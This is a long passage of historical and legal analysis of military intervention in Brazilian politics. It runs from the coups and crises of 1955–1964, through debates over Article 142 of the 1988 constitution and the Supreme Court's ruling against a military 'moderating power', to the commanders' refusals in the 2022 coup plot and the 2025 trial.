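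That night General Odílio Denys, who commanded the troops in Rio, persuaded Lott to act before Lott's successor could take over. By morning the army held the capital. Luz escaped with Lacerda and Mamede aboard the cruiser *Tamandaré*, under fire from the army's coastal forts, hoping to set up a government in São Paulo. The navy and air ministers backed Luz, but the army in São Paulo sided with Lott, and the ship turned back.

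Congress gave the coup a legal form within hours. The Chamber voted 185 to 72 to declare Luz unable to serve, with the UDN opposed, and the presidency passed to Nereu Ramos, who led the Senate. When Café Filho recovered and tried to return ten days later, soldiers surrounded his apartment and Congress barred him too. He appealed to the Supreme Court, where Justice Nelson Hungria wrote that judges could not defeat a successful armed rising. The court postponed the case until a state of siege ended. Kubitschek took office on 31 January 1956 and kept Lott as war minister.

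Lott called the operation a return to the existing constitutional order. He had prevented two men from exercising the presidency so that the winner of an election could have it, which made his action both a coup and a defence of the constitution. It was also the clearest case of what the phrase "within the limits of the law" allowed, because a minister who owed obedience to the acting president judged for himself that the president was helping to break the law. The phrase also allowed an officer with worse judgement or motives to do the same.

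### 1961: a divided army and a compromise

Kubitschek's successor, Jânio Quadros, resigned without warning on 25 August 1961, after seven months in office. Brazilians elected presidents and vice-presidents separately, and Goulart had been re-elected vice-president as the running mate of Quadros's main opponent. He was on an official visit to China when Quadros resigned. The three service ministers announced that Goulart must not take office as president, because they regarded him as an ally of communists in the unions. One of the ministers, Denys, had helped to secure Goulart's first inauguration in 1955. The navy minister, Sílvio Heck, had captained the *Tamandaré*.

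This time the ministers controlled the high command of all three services, but far fewer civilians backed them. Congress refused to bar Goulart, and several newspapers that disliked him still supported following the constitution. Leonel Brizola, Goulart's brother-in-law and governor of Rio Grande do Sul, barricaded himself in his palace in Porto Alegre and linked radio stations into a "legality network" to urge civilians and soldiers to resist. Lott, by then retired, published an appeal defending Goulart's right to take office, and Denys had him arrested.

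The ministers ordered General José Machado Lopes, who commanded the Third Army in the south, to suppress Brizola. On 28 August he instead went to the palace and declared his support for the constitution. Sergeants at the nearby Canoas air base blocked an ordered air attack on the palace by keeping the planes on the ground. The ministers could now install their choice only by fighting one of the strongest forces in the country, but Machado Lopes could not easily march on Brasília either.

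Neither side could win quickly, so civilian politicians worked out a compromise. On 2 September Congress amended the constitution to create a parliamentary system, which moved most executive power from the president to a prime minister. Goulart accepted the terms and took office on 7 September, with the moderate Tancredo Neves as prime minister. The officers who had tried to exclude him and those who had defended him could both claim some success, because the elected successor had become president but with less power.

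The compromise avoided a civil war, but Congress had rewritten the constitution in a few days under threat of one. In January 1963 voters restored presidential government by more than four to one. For Stepan's model, the 1961 crisis shows that senior commanders could fail when civilians withheld approval. The outcome also depended heavily on people well below those commanders. A general refused an order and sergeants grounded aircraft, which gave Congress time to bargain.

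### Why the pattern broke in 1964

When Goulart regained full powers, growth was slow and inflation was about 80 per cent a year. Congress blocked his plans for land and tax reform, and by early 1964 he was appealing to crowds and unions to force them through. The governors of three of the most important states, including Lacerda, were working against him. Businessmen, most large newspapers and huge crowds of middle-class marchers called for his removal.

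Many officers still hesitated until they began to fear for discipline. Sergeants had rebelled in Brasília in September 1963. In March 1964 sailors mutinied in Rio. Goulart let them go unpunished, then addressed a meeting of sergeants. Stepan argues that the fear of mutiny briefly united officers who disagreed about almost everything else.

On 31 March a general in Minas Gerais sent his troops towards Rio. General Amaury Kruel, a friend of Goulart's who commanded the army in São Paulo, asked him to break with the main labour federation, and joined the revolt when Goulart refused. Unions called a general strike and Brizola urged resistance, but Goulart chose not to fight and left for Uruguay. On 9 April the three commanders-in-chief issued an Institutional Act, in which they declared that the revolution "legitimates itself" and did not need Congress to legitimate it. They removed forty members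 of Congress, suspended the political rights of a hundred people for ten years and retired 122 officers. Castello Branco, who had warned against such a regime in 1955, became its first president, and the military stayed in power for 21 years.

In Stepan's account, officers by 1964 no longer held either of the beliefs that had kept earlier interventions short. Earlier crises concerned a particular government, and officers could expect another civilian to do better. By 1964 politicians on the left and right thought the political system itself was unworkable, so it was no longer clear who should receive power once the president had gone. Officers had also gained confidence. At the Higher War College, founded in 1949, they had studied the economy and administration alongside civilians, drawn up development plans and worked out a doctrine that internal security depended on all these areas.

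Stepan rejected the idea that this doctrine came mainly from the United States, which was urging Latin American armies to prepare for internal war. General Golbery do Couto e Silva was writing about the subject at the college in the mid-1950s, years before Washington took it up. In 1963 only two of the 112 Latin American officers who graduated from the American special warfare school at Fort Bragg were Brazilian, but about a third of the Brazilian army's line generals in January 1964 had taken some course in the United States. Stepan concluded that Washington had helped to weaken Goulart and reinforced trends already under way. He wrote before papers released in 1976 revealed that Washington had also sent a naval force towards Brazil with fuel for the rebels, in case they needed it. The force turned back because Goulart fell before it arrived. The papers show a deeper American commitment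 than Stepan knew of, but they do not explain why so few Brazilian units defended the president.

Stepan also denied that the regime had been bound to fall. The officers closest to American Cold War policy had lost in 1955 and 1961, and he thought Goulart's own decisions in the last weeks helped them win in 1964.

### Whose interests moderation served

The Marxist philosopher João Quartim de Moraes thought the model of the army as moderator was a myth. According to Codato's summary in *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (II)*, he argued that each supposed mediation was a victory for one alliance of civilians and officers over another, and that the losers were nearly always the same. In his account, officers often imposed their decisions on civilians by blackmail, and the language of moderation hid the class interests at work. He also objected to comparing the army with the emperor, because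 one man could hold a neutral office in a way that a large and divided army could not.

The five episodes give this criticism considerable support. Except in Lott's coup, which kept two of Kubitschek's opponents out of the presidency, officers always set out to remove or exclude Vargas or one of his political heirs. The UDN, which lost the presidential elections of 1945, 1950 and 1955, was usually on the side asking for the army's help. It is hard to call the army a neutral arbiter when most of the complaints it heard came from one party and concerned the same opponents.

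Some of the other criticisms of Stepan are weaker. Codato reports that Quartim de Moraes accused him of treating the military as a united bloc, but Stepan's model assumes political differences among officers, and he describes the corps as deeply divided in 1955 and 1961. He also didn't claim that intervention served everyone equally. He called the military's role conservative and expected civilians to call in the military when excluded groups mobilised, which is close to what his critics say about class.

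Domínguez Reyes points out that although Stepan reports that officers saw themselves as above class conflict, Stepan's own data show that the middle sectors from which many of them came felt threatened under Goulart. Class helps explain why Goulart met more resistance than Kubitschek, whose party included many landowners and who posed little danger to property. It is less useful for explaining why Machado Lopes defended Goulart's right to office in 1961. Stepan's attention to what officers thought legitimate explains that better.

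The historian José Murilo de Carvalho, whom Mello quotes, sees a vicious circle in which the armed forces step in to protect stability, but their interventions keep democratic habits from taking root, which leads to the next crisis. He called the army a "destabilising power" in his work on the republic before 1930, a period outside Stepan's model, but the circle fits the later years too. As long as a losing party could hope for a coup, it had less reason to accept defeat and prepare for the next election.

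Stepan's defenders can point out that civilians did ask the army to intervene. Castello Branco complained in 1964 of politicians who had been coming to the barracks since 1930 to stir up the soldiers, and compared them to camp followers. Lacerda had called for military action in 1954, 1955 and 1964, and he expected to run for president in 1965. The generals cancelled that election, and in December 1968 they took away his political rights.

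## How Article 142 came to be read as permission to intervene

Brazil's generals returned the presidency to a civilian in 1985, and an elected assembly wrote a new constitution in 1987 and 1988. Its Article 142 describes the armed forces and their tasks in a single sentence. Over the following decades, some lawyers, officers and politicians came to read that sentence as permission for the army to settle disputes between the president, Congress and the Supreme Court.

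### The wording

Article 142 calls the navy, army and air force permanent and regular national institutions, bases them on "hierarchy and discipline", and places them under the "supreme authority" of the president. It gives them three tasks: to defend the country, to guarantee the constitutional powers and, "on the initiative of any of these", to guarantee law and order.

The first clause puts the president in command of the armed forces. Article 84 also makes him supreme commander and lets him appoint the head of each service. According to a 2020 legal opinion written for the Chamber of Deputies, he outranks every other military authority but is still subject to the constitution.

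The first task, defending the country, mainly against foreign enemies, has caused little argument, but the second, guaranteeing the constitutional powers, has caused a great deal. Those powers are the legislature, the executive and the courts. Guaranteeing them may mean protecting all three from outsiders, such as armed rebels, or protecting one of them from another. Congress has never defined the phrase by law. As Freitas and Meyer note in *Forças Armadas e a Constituição de 1988* (2024), the definition comes from a Defence Ministry ordinance, which describes operations to secure the free exercise of the three powers, "independently and harmoniously", in normal times and in crises. An officer who wanted to settle disputes between the powers could find some encouragement in that wording.

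Under Article 142, the armed forces may act to guarantee law and order only on the initiative of "any of these", meaning the constitutional powers, so they cannot start such an operation themselves. The 1946 constitution had no such condition. The 1988 text also omits the old phrase "within the limits of the law".

### Colonels, deputies and a bargain

The commission that wrote the first draft, led by the jurist Afonso Arinos, included almost nothing about the purpose of the armed forces and left the matter to ordinary legislation. The army wanted its role defined in the constitution itself. Continentino and Figueiredo count the military among the most effective lobbies in the assembly. The army's communications centre supplied the words about hierarchy, discipline and the president's supreme authority. Ricardo Fiuza, the deputy who wrote the report for the subcommittee on defence, copied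 them exactly. He admitted that three army colonels had helped him and that he had received part of the text already written.

Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa nº 2.866, de 2020* (2020), a legal note by a Senate consultant, reviews the subcommittee's debates as recorded in the assembly's official journal. Members argued mainly about whether troops should deal only with foreign enemies or also with disorder at home. Nobody defended the wording as a grant of moderating power. General Euler Bentes Monteiro told members that the constitution should end that historic role because a right to intervene in politics would place the armed forces above the state, and "we have just lived through that experience."

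Fiuza reported that most members accepted a domestic role for the military, provided that it could neither initiate an intervention nor judge when, how and where to intervene. Some colleagues feared that the phrase "law and order" would give the army supremacy over the other powers. Fiuza replied that the phrase restricted the army, and that anyone determined to distort the text could do so whatever words the assembly chose.

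He also accepted a proposal from José Genoíno, Haroldo Lima and others to delete "within the limits of the law". He explained that soldiers would no longer be free to examine the merits of orders from the constitutional powers. The deletion removed the legal basis for a coup like Marshal Lott's in 1955.

The text from Fiuza's subcommittee still let the armed forces guarantee law and order without a request from anyone, while the final text allowed this only on request. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, then a senator and later president, was one of the article's main negotiators, according to Continentino and Figueiredo. He said in 1987 that the constitution was not restoring the moderating power. But if the assembly chose parliamentary government, he wanted to take that function from the armed forces, "who always liked having it", and give it to an elected president. His plan resembled Constant's,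 since a prime minister would have run the government while the head of state stood above it. But the assembly kept the presidential system, which the military also favoured, and the president remained the active head of one of the three powers.

The politicians and officers who made the bargain remembered it differently. Bachur (2022), in *Forças Armadas e crise da democracia no Brasil*, quotes the journalist Luiz Maklouf Carvalho's interviews with José Sarney, then president, and General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, his army minister. Sarney said there had been a risk of a coup when some members tried to bar the forces from acting inside the country, and that the deputy Bernardo Cabral had made a deal the general could accept. Leônidas said he had involved himself personally. He cited the American military oath to defend the constitution against enemies "foreign and domestic", and agreed with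 those who said Article 142 made the armed forces a moderating power.

The oath is a poor precedent, since members of the United States Congress swear nearly the same words and nobody thinks it makes them commanders. Freitas and Meyer also report that the assembly's records show it expressly rejected the general's idea of a moderating role. Those records were made at the time, so they deserve more weight than recollections from decades later, and they suggest that the army won a place in internal security under threat of a coup, but no right to arbitrate. But the army trains its own officers and can teach them its own version of the bargain, and many seem to have learned the general's version.

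### The case for intervention

The best-known advocate of the interventionist reading is Ives Gandra da Silva Martins, a law professor from São Paulo who says he has taught it since the constitution was new. In a 2011 article he complained that the Supreme Court was doing Congress's job of making law. His examples included the court's recognition of same-sex unions and a then-pending case on the abortion of foetuses with anencephaly, a fatal failure of the brain to develop. Article 49 requires Congress to protect its lawmaking powers from the other branches. Martins concluded that Congress could annul such decisions, and that if the court did not accept the annulment, the armed forces could make it obey the constitution.

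The strongest version of the argument starts with the structure of the sentence. The drafters listed the guarantee of the constitutional powers separately from law and order, so it should mean more than helping the police. They let "any" of the powers call on the armed forces, which would be of little use to Congress or the courts if the president could ignore them. And the Supreme Court has the last word on what the constitution means, so nobody can appeal to a higher court when it takes over a decision that belongs to Congress. Somebody must be able to restore the balance, and the article's place in the part of the constitution on defending the state and democratic institutions suggests that the armed forces can.

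Martins also set limits that many of his admirers ignored. In May 2020 he wrote that a branch of government that felt "run over" by another could ask the armed forces to act as a moderating power, but only on that one point and only if the other branch had actually broken the law. The forces would say which reading of the law was correct and then withdraw. He told an interviewer that month that removing judges or members of Congress would be a coup.

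Two other lawyers reached a similar conclusion without relying on the emperor's moderating power. Freitas and Meyer report that Adilson Dallari rejects the idea of such a power but would allow the forces to intervene as a last resort if the Supreme Court itself broke the constitutional balance. He had in mind the inquiry the court had opened into false news and threats against its members. Amauri Saad, in a 2021 book on Article 142, blamed the controversy on the court's disregard for individual rights and the president's prerogatives. He argued that the constitution did not need to mention a moderating power for the forces to act "for the guarantee of the constitutional powers". Continentino and Figueiredo, citing press reports, describe him as one of the main writers of the draft decree that investigators found after the attack of 8 January 2023.

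### What the critics answer

Martins's case depends on there being no other remedy, but there usually is one. Bachur points out that if Congress dislikes a ruling on marriage, it can amend the constitution. Freitas and Meyer add that the Senate can try Supreme Court justices under a 1950 law on impeachable offences. Military intervention would need only one aggrieved branch of government and a willing army, whereas both of these routes are slow and need large majorities, which may be why they appeal less to people who are losing.

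Martins's promise of a narrow intervention is also hard to believe. Courts decide which reading of the law is correct, and Article 102 gives the Supreme Court the job of guarding the constitution. If judges refused to give way, the soldiers would have to force them or withdraw. Under Martins's reading, one disobedient branch would be enough to bring in the army. Lenio Streck, whose articles on the subject appear in Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Ofício "S" n° 13, de 2023* (2023), an opinion by a national lawyers' institute, observed that democracy would then be at risk with every Supreme Court decision.

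According to the Senado Federal note, Article 142 mentions the constitutional powers separately to cover armed threats to all three branches from outside them, such as an attempted coup. The note adds that the drafters of 1988 would have had to be "insane" to entrust the separation of powers to a force that obeys the head of one branch. The jurists Thomaz Pereira and Diego Werneck Arguelhes compared the supposed power to a Trojan horse that nobody could see for thirty years.

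These answers are convincing as law. The note's author knew of no nationally known jurist besides Martins who defended the reading. But Bachur goes too far when he says that the article has no grey areas. Streck was also arguing against the left-wing philosopher Vladimir Safatle, who had written in a newspaper that Article 142 did permit military intervention and who regarded this as a defect. Since Martins, a conservative lawyer, and Safatle, a radical critic of the army, both read the article this way, it is at least badly written for its purpose.

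### Two different arbiters

Supporters of intervention often treated two conflicting claims as one. In Martins's version, the armed forces arbitrate. He accepted that a president who was a party to the dispute could not command them in settling it, and wrote that the commanders of the three services would then restore law and order themselves. Article 142 puts those commanders under the president's supreme authority, with no exception for disputes that involve him.

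In the other version, the president arbitrates and the army carries out his decision. Continentino and Figueiredo describe a reading in which the president, as commander-in-chief, guards the constitution and may impose his will on the other branches. The political scientists Christian Lynch and Paulo Cassimiro, whom they cite, trace this reading partly to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who argued in the last years of the Weimar Republic that the president, not a court, should guard the constitution. The chain of command stays intact in this version, but the president cannot claim to be neutral because he is a party to the dispute he is deciding.

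President Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, used the ambiguity. At a cabinet meeting on 22 April 2020 he cited Article 142 as allowing the forces to "intervene to restore order in Brazil", and the idea gained ground after the Supreme Court released his remarks, according to an opinion of the Brazilian bar association, OAB (2023). On 28 May he shared an interview with Martins on Twitter. Under Martins's theory, Bolsonaro would have lost command of the troops in any dispute between him and the court, though his supporters seldom mentioned this.

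### When both sides ask for troops

The difference matters most when two branches call on the army against each other. Suppose a president starts governing by decree on matters the constitution reserves for Congress. The head of the Senate, who also presides over Congress, asks for troops to stop him. The president says Congress is obstructing the executive and asks for troops to clear the Congress building.

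Under Martins's theory both requests are valid, since each comes from a constitutional power that claims another has encroached on its authority. Only the side that has actually been wronged deserves help, so someone has to decide which side that is. The president cannot decide because he is a party to the dispute, so the decision falls to the three service commanders. He appointed them, and under Article 84 he can replace them before they answer. The theory does not address what happens if he does, or if the army supports Congress and the navy supports him. Although the article names one commander, the theory turns a political dispute into a dispute over who commands the armed forces.

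If the president is the arbiter, the case is easy. He decides in his own favour.

Complementary Law 97 of 1999, which regulates the use of the armed forces, sets out the procedure in Article 15. The heads of the Supreme Court, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies may each ask the president for troops, but he decides. He may also act on his own initiative. If he agrees to a request, he orders the defence minister to activate the forces. In the example, the Senate's request therefore goes to the president it accuses, who refuses it, while his own order goes straight to the minister.

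The same article sets conditions for a law-and-order operation, known in Brazil as a GLO. The ordinary police must first have proved unavailable, non-existent or insufficient, and the operation must be temporary and confined to an area fixed in advance. These rules are for public security and do not fit clearing out a legislature. But the president or a state governor formally certifies that the police have failed, so a dishonest president could meet the first condition by certifying it himself. A 2001 decree loosened the conditions further by allowing troops at events, including elections, where the authorities merely expect disorder. Freitas and Meyer question whether the decree goes beyond what the law permits.

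Streck relied on this procedure in his reply to Martins because it prevents any branch from approaching the army directly. This is a good answer to the reading in which the commanders arbitrate, but it is less useful against a president who wants to arbitrate, since every request for troops goes through him.

### The case before the Supreme Court

In 2020, the Democratic Labour Party (PDT) filed ADI 6457 with the Supreme Court, challenging parts of Complementary Law 97 that repeat or apply Article 142.

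The party first asked the court to confine the president's "supreme authority" to the powers listed in Article 84. It then asked the court to limit the military's three constitutional tasks to formal emergencies: federal intervention, in which the national government takes over functions of a state, and the state of defence and the state of siege, which both require congressional approval. This limit would have barred troops from ordinary police work. Finally, the party asked the court to suspend the rule that lets the president decide on requests from the other branches, because the rule made the heads of those branches depend on his goodwill.

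In an interim ruling on 12 June 2020, the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Medida Cautelar na Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 6.457*, Justice Luiz Fux held that the military's mission does not include acting as a moderating power between the executive, the legislature and the courts. The president's command of the forces is limited, and he may not use it to interfere with the other branches. No one may use the procedure for requesting troops as a way to set one branch against another. Law-and-order operations are for grave and concrete breaches of public security, after ordinary means have failed, and they remain under the permanent control of the other branches.

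Fux answered both versions of the interventionist reading. He said that the version with the army as arbiter assumes neutral and autonomous armed forces, while the constitution puts them under the president, so treating them as a moderating power would place the executive above the other branches. He answered the version with the president as arbiter by citing Article 85, which makes it an impeachable offence to obstruct the judiciary or the carrying out of court decisions. No president could commit that offence if presidents were entitled to overrule judges with troops.

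He granted the first request in substance, though he described the result as an explanation that neither reduced nor enlarged the president's powers. He refused the second because limiting troops to formal emergencies would have ruled out work he considered lawful, including border control and the handling of migration from Venezuela. He listed presidential decrees that had sent soldiers to guard the 2016 Olympics, polling places and prisons, and to patrol cities such as Natal and Recife. He said the court could not remove something from the constitution that its drafters had chosen to keep.

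He also refused to suspend the president's right to decide on requests. Otherwise the head of any branch would have had authority over the armed forces, which the constitution gives only to the president. This is sensible as a rule of command, since an army that four people could activate would be dangerous. It also leaves the president in control of which requests go ahead, a danger Fux addressed by holding that the president may not lawfully send troops against the other branches. Both requests in the example fail, because the Senate must use impeachment or the courts and the president's order to clear the building is illegal.

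In the same month, Justice Luís Roberto Barroso rejected a separate petition that asked the court to have the use of Article 142 against threats to democracy regulated. He found no gap in the law and wrote that "in democracies there are no guardians". Bolsonaro and his defence minister issued a note saying that the armed forces would not carry out absurd orders, such as seizing power. It said they would also not accept an attempt by another branch, apparently the judiciary, to take power through "political judgments".

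Fux's ruling needed the full court's confirmation, which took almost four years. The justices finished voting on 8 April 2024 and upheld his position 11 to 0, according to Agência Brasil's *Supreme Court asserts Armed Forces do not serve as "moderating power"*. Justice Flávio Dino had published his vote on the sixtieth anniversary of the 1964 coup. According to Brasil de Fato, he wanted the Defence Ministry to send the decision to every military unit and training school to correct false ideas that had reached some members of the forces.

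### Beyond the court's reach

The judgment settled the legal question. An officer, minister or president can no longer claim that Article 142 is unclear about military arbitration, and a soldier who refuses to march on Congress can cite a unanimous ruling. Officers who have to guess what their colleagues will do also know that those colleagues know the answer.

The ruling was less likely to persuade people who already believed in the theory. They thought the Supreme Court was the branch that had overstepped, so they saw the ruling as the court clearing itself. Bachur notes that the losing side normally keeps its complaints private after a final court decision, but that this did not happen after June 2020. Freitas and Meyer describe official statements during the 2022 election that still presented the armed forces as moderators and guardians of democracy. Bachur blames the military schools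 and clubs, which have kept their own account of 1964 and of the constitution. Dino's proposal was meant to address the same problem.

The court also cannot send anyone to enforce its reading. If a president gives an illegal order, the judges depend on a minister, a general or a colonel to recognise that it is illegal and refuse. Under Fux's ruling, obedience still has legal limits, even though the assembly deleted the old phrase. In an emergency, officers would again be the first to apply those limits.

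Bachur therefore wants to amend Article 142. He would explicitly subordinate the forces to civilian power, delete their duty to guarantee the constitutional powers, and let soldiers support the police only in exceptional cases. He admits that once Congress began revising the article, it might approve something worse, with a clearer right to intervene. An amendment needs the support of three-fifths of each house in two rounds of voting. In early 2026 the assembly's wording was still in force, and Continentino and Figueiredo were still calling for revision. They also doubted that the wording was the main problem, since people who want a military takeover could find an excuse in another clause.

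## The Brazilian commanders' choice in 2022 and the trials that followed

In the last weeks of 2022 President Jair Bolsonaro, who had just lost an election, looked for a legal way to stay in office. Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, then head of the air force, told the police that the president had raised three options: a law-and-order operation (GLO), a state of defence and a state of siege. Only the first comes under Article 142. Justice Alexandre de Moraes released Baptista Júnior's statement and that of the army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, in March 2024, and Brasil de Fato reported on them. Both men said they had turned Bolsonaro down.

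Prosecutors charged neither of them. Both gave evidence as witnesses, to the police in early 2024 and to the Supreme Court in May 2025. Much of what the public knows about the meetings comes from them, and both had reasons to present their own conduct favorably.

### The camps

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the run-off on 30 October 2022 with 50.9 per cent of the vote. Bolsonaro's supporters blocked highways, then set up camps outside army bases, including the headquarters in Brasília, and called on the soldiers to intervene. Military inspectors had found no fraud in the voting system. But according to Jornal do Tocantins, the defence minister, General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, said that their work could neither confirm nor deny that the election was clean.

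On 11 November the three service chiefs published a joint note condemning both possible excesses by demonstrators and possible restrictions of rights by public officials. Many people took it as support for the camps. Lieutenant Colonel Mauro Cid, the president's aide-de-camp, told Freire Gomes in an audio message how much the note had helped to keep them going. In messages published by Congresso em Foco, another officer asked Cid whether the armed forces would protect demonstrators who went to Congress and the Supreme Court, and Cid said they would. Freire Gomes told the police that readers had misunderstood the note and that its point was that such protests belonged at the legislature, not outside barracks.

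He also said he had left the camps alone because no court had ordered their removal and a 2019 legal opinion gave the army power only to protect its own property and staff. A congressional inquiry, which can only recommend charges, had taken a harsher view in 2023. According to a paper in the records of the Senado Federal, its report accused him of neglecting his duty, since the Brasília camp stood a few metres from his official residence.

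Meanwhile, officers were putting pressure on Freire Gomes, the army commander. An unsigned letter to him, presented as the work of serving senior officers, began to circulate on 28 November. He told the police that its reference to cowardice was aimed at him and that the army had punished some of the soldiers involved, but he named none of them in his statement.

### What the decrees would have done

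The police concluded that the first draft ordered the arrest of Moraes, of his fellow justice Gilmar Mendes and of Rodrigo Pacheco, the head of Congress. Bolsonaro then cut the list to Moraes alone, according to Correio Braziliense (2024). Moraes also headed the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections. Cid, who had made a plea agreement, said the revised draft also provided for a new presidential election, according to O Jacaré (2025), which cited the charge.

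A later version declared a state of defence and set up a commission to examine whether the election was lawful. Freire Gomes said one of the drafts he saw matched a text police found in January 2023 at the home of Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's justice minister. That text applied the state of defence to the electoral court's headquarters and gave the Defence Ministry eight of the commission's seventeen seats, including the chair.

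Article 136 of the constitution lets a president declare a state of defence in a limited area for up to thirty days, renewable once, when grave instability threatens public order. He must send the decree to Congress within 24 hours, and Congress can end it. While it lasts, he may restrict assembly and the privacy of communications, but nothing in the article lets him take over a court or reopen an election. The judges and their staff would therefore have had no duty to admit the commission, which would have needed soldiers to enter the court.

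### Three chiefs, three answers

On 7 December Nogueira summoned commanders to the library of the Alvorada Palace, the president's residence. The charge, quoted in Crusoé's *Como a PGR enquadrou Jair Bolsonaro na trama golpista*, lists Freire Gomes, Nogueira and the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, among those who saw the draft that morning. It does not list Baptista Júnior. According to Brazil Reports, Freire Gomes said that Bolsonaro described the document as still under study and promised to keep the commanders informed.

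Nogueira presented the new version to all three chiefs at the Defence Ministry on 14 December. Baptista Júnior told the police that he asked whether the document would prevent the elected president from taking office. Nogueira did not answer. Baptista Júnior said he would not even accept a copy, and left the room. Freire Gomes also rejected the document. According to Baptista Júnior's account in IHU (2025), Garnier expressed no objection.

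Both witnesses said that Garnier had gone further at one of the meetings with Bolsonaro, but their accounts differed. Freire Gomes told police that Garnier had placed himself at the president's disposal, while Baptista Júnior told them that Garnier had offered his troops. Freire Gomes later told the Supreme Court that Garnier had said he was with the president, and that he could not tell what the admiral had meant. Moraes warned him that a witness must not hold back. Baptista Júnior repeated his version. Garnier denied it in June 2025, telling the court that he had offered no troops for a coup. The court later convicted him.

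The two witnesses also differ over what Freire Gomes said to Bolsonaro. Baptista Júnior told the police that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he attempted such an act. In court he added that Freire Gomes had said this calmly and politely. Freire Gomes recalled telling Bolsonaro that nothing more could be done about the election result and that acting on the proposals could make him criminally liable. He denied in court that he had placed Bolsonaro under arrest, but Baptista Júnior had described only a warning. The statements give no date for the exchange.

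Baptista Júnior had no obvious reason to invent the threat, since his account gave Freire Gomes the credit. Freire Gomes had some reason to play it down, because many of his fellow officers would have seen a threat to arrest the commander-in-chief as insubordination. Both men agree that Freire Gomes told the president the plan was criminal.

### A refusal without an order

Bolsonaro never signed a decree, so neither commander disobeyed a formal order. No court had ruled on the plan, because nobody outside a small circle knew about it. Luiz Fux had already rejected the army's supposed moderating power in an interim decision in 2020, but the commanders had to apply that decision to this case themselves. They turned the plan down in private meetings and went on commanding their services, whereas Marshal Lott in 1955 and General Machado Lopes in 1961 had taken a public stand.

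They did not warn Congress, the courts or the president-elect, and the public learned of the meetings only in September 2023, when the press reported on Cid's testimony. Their silence avoided an open fight between the president and his army. It also left him in command of the armed forces, and free to seek support from other officers, until the end of the month. Prosecutors alleged that he sought it from the general in charge of the army's land operations, but the court acquitted that general in November 2025 for lack of evidence.

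Freire Gomes's answer mattered more than his colleague's because the army is much larger than the other two services. Baptista Júnior told the police that the coup might have gone ahead if the army commander had agreed.

### Why they said no

Both men gave legal reasons, and Baptista Júnior's behaviour on 14 December fits his. He asked one question about what the decree would do, and left when he did not get an answer. Freire Gomes's legal reasons are harder to assess. He cited the law when he refused to help the president, and again when he explained why he had not removed people calling for a coup outside his headquarters. He may have been sincere both times, but leaving the protesters there also spared him a clash with the president's supporters.

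The plan's chances were also poor. Foreign governments and the heads of both houses of Congress had recognised Lula's victory within hours. The electoral court had rejected a challenge from Bolsonaro's party and fined the party. No civilian coalition like that of 1964 existed in 2022. Bolsonaro told the court that he had discussed only constitutional options and that there had been no climate or solid base for doing anything. Still, the plan's chances depended heavily on what Freire Gomes decided.

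Foreign pressure probably led the commanders to expect worse consequences from backing a coup. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told a meeting of defence ministers in Brasília in July 2022 that armed forces must be under firm civilian control, and that September the US Senate called for a review of aid to any Brazilian government that came to power by a coup. Brazil's armed forces buy American equipment and train with American forces. But Garnier received the same warnings and, by his colleagues' account, was still willing to go along. Foreign pressure may have strengthened the other commanders' refusal, but there is little direct evidence that it caused it.

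There is better evidence that Freire Gomes had to worry about a split. In an audio message that police recovered, a colonel said that five of the sixteen generals in the army's high command did not want a coup, three wanted one very much, and the others were in their "comfort zone". If he was right, half the high command was waiting, as the coordination account predicts, and at least five generals would have resisted an order to support the decree. The commander's clear refusal gave the undecided generals a reason not to join a coup.

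General Walter Braga Netto, a former defence minister and Bolsonaro's running mate, tried to change those calculations. According to the police, he urged contacts to attack the two commanders on social media, and in one message he called Baptista Júnior a traitor to his country and praised Garnier. The campaign failed, but it suggests the plotters thought the commanders' standing with their own officers was a weak point.

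Legal conviction seems the best explanation for Baptista Júnior's refusal. Freire Gomes had reason to refuse because of the law, the poor odds and the unity of the army, so his refusal cannot show which he would have put first if they had conflicted.

### 8 January 2023

Lula took office on 1 January. A week later thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters, many of them from the camp at army headquarters, walked to the centre of Brasília and broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Many hoped to provoke the armed forces into removing the new president.

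Lula's defence minister suggested a GLO, and Lula refused. He said later that it would have let some general take over the government. Instead, he placed the capital's police under federal control, and they cleared the buildings by evening.

The rioters returned to the camp, and the police followed to arrest them. Soldiers with armoured vehicles blocked the way. The new army commander, General Júlio César de Arruda, opposed a night-time operation. The general in charge of troops in the region later testified that he had telephoned Lula, warned him that going in after dark could cause bloodshed, and obtained his agreement to wait. Police arrested about 1,200 people there the next morning. Some officials suspected that the delay had let soldiers' relatives and retired officers escape arrest.

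The president accepted the army's argument for waiting, which was reasonable because the camp was dark and crowded and held families. But the army had protected the camp for two months, and that night its troops stood between the police and people who had just attacked all three branches of government. Lula dismissed Arruda on 21 January. Appearing as a witness before the Supreme Court in 2025, Arruda said he had not prevented arrests and had only wanted them coordinated.

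When the army's previous commander made his choice in December, and again that night in January, generals avoided a confrontation that could have set soldiers against people close to them. This helped the elected president in December and those who wanted him removed in January. An army that puts its own unity first may refuse to join a coup and still be slow to act against people who call for one.

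In August 2023 the prosecutor-general's office (PGR, 2023) charged seven senior officers of the capital's police over their failure to stop the attack, and the Supreme Court convicted five of them in December 2025. The generals responsible for the camp faced no comparable case.

### The verdict of September 2025

In February 2025 the prosecutor-general charged Bolsonaro and seven others as the core of the plot. The First Panel, made up of five Supreme Court justices, accepted the charges in March. Garnier's lawyer had asked why prosecutors had not accused the other two commanders, according to Brasil de Fato (2025). Prosecutors relied on evidence that those two had refused to back the plot and that Garnier had agreed to.

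Brazil's criminal code punishes the *attempt* to overthrow an elected government by violence or serious threat, since nobody could prosecute a coup that had succeeded. The case therefore depended on whether the defendants had begun to carry out a plan or had only discussed one. Bolsonaro's lawyers argued that he had signed nothing and deployed nobody, and that the law does not punish thoughts or preparation. Brazilian law also excuses people who voluntarily abandon a crime. The police had concluded, in a report quoted by Brasil de Fato, that the coup failed because of circumstances outside Bolsonaro's control. On this view, the two commanders' refusal was evidence against him, because it meant that others had stopped him.

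The panel reached its verdict on 11 September 2025. Wikipedia's *Trial for the 2022–2023 Brazilian coup plot* lists Moraes, Flávio Dino, Cármen Lúcia and Cristiano Zanin in the majority and Fux in dissent.

| Defendant | Role | Sentence | Fux's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
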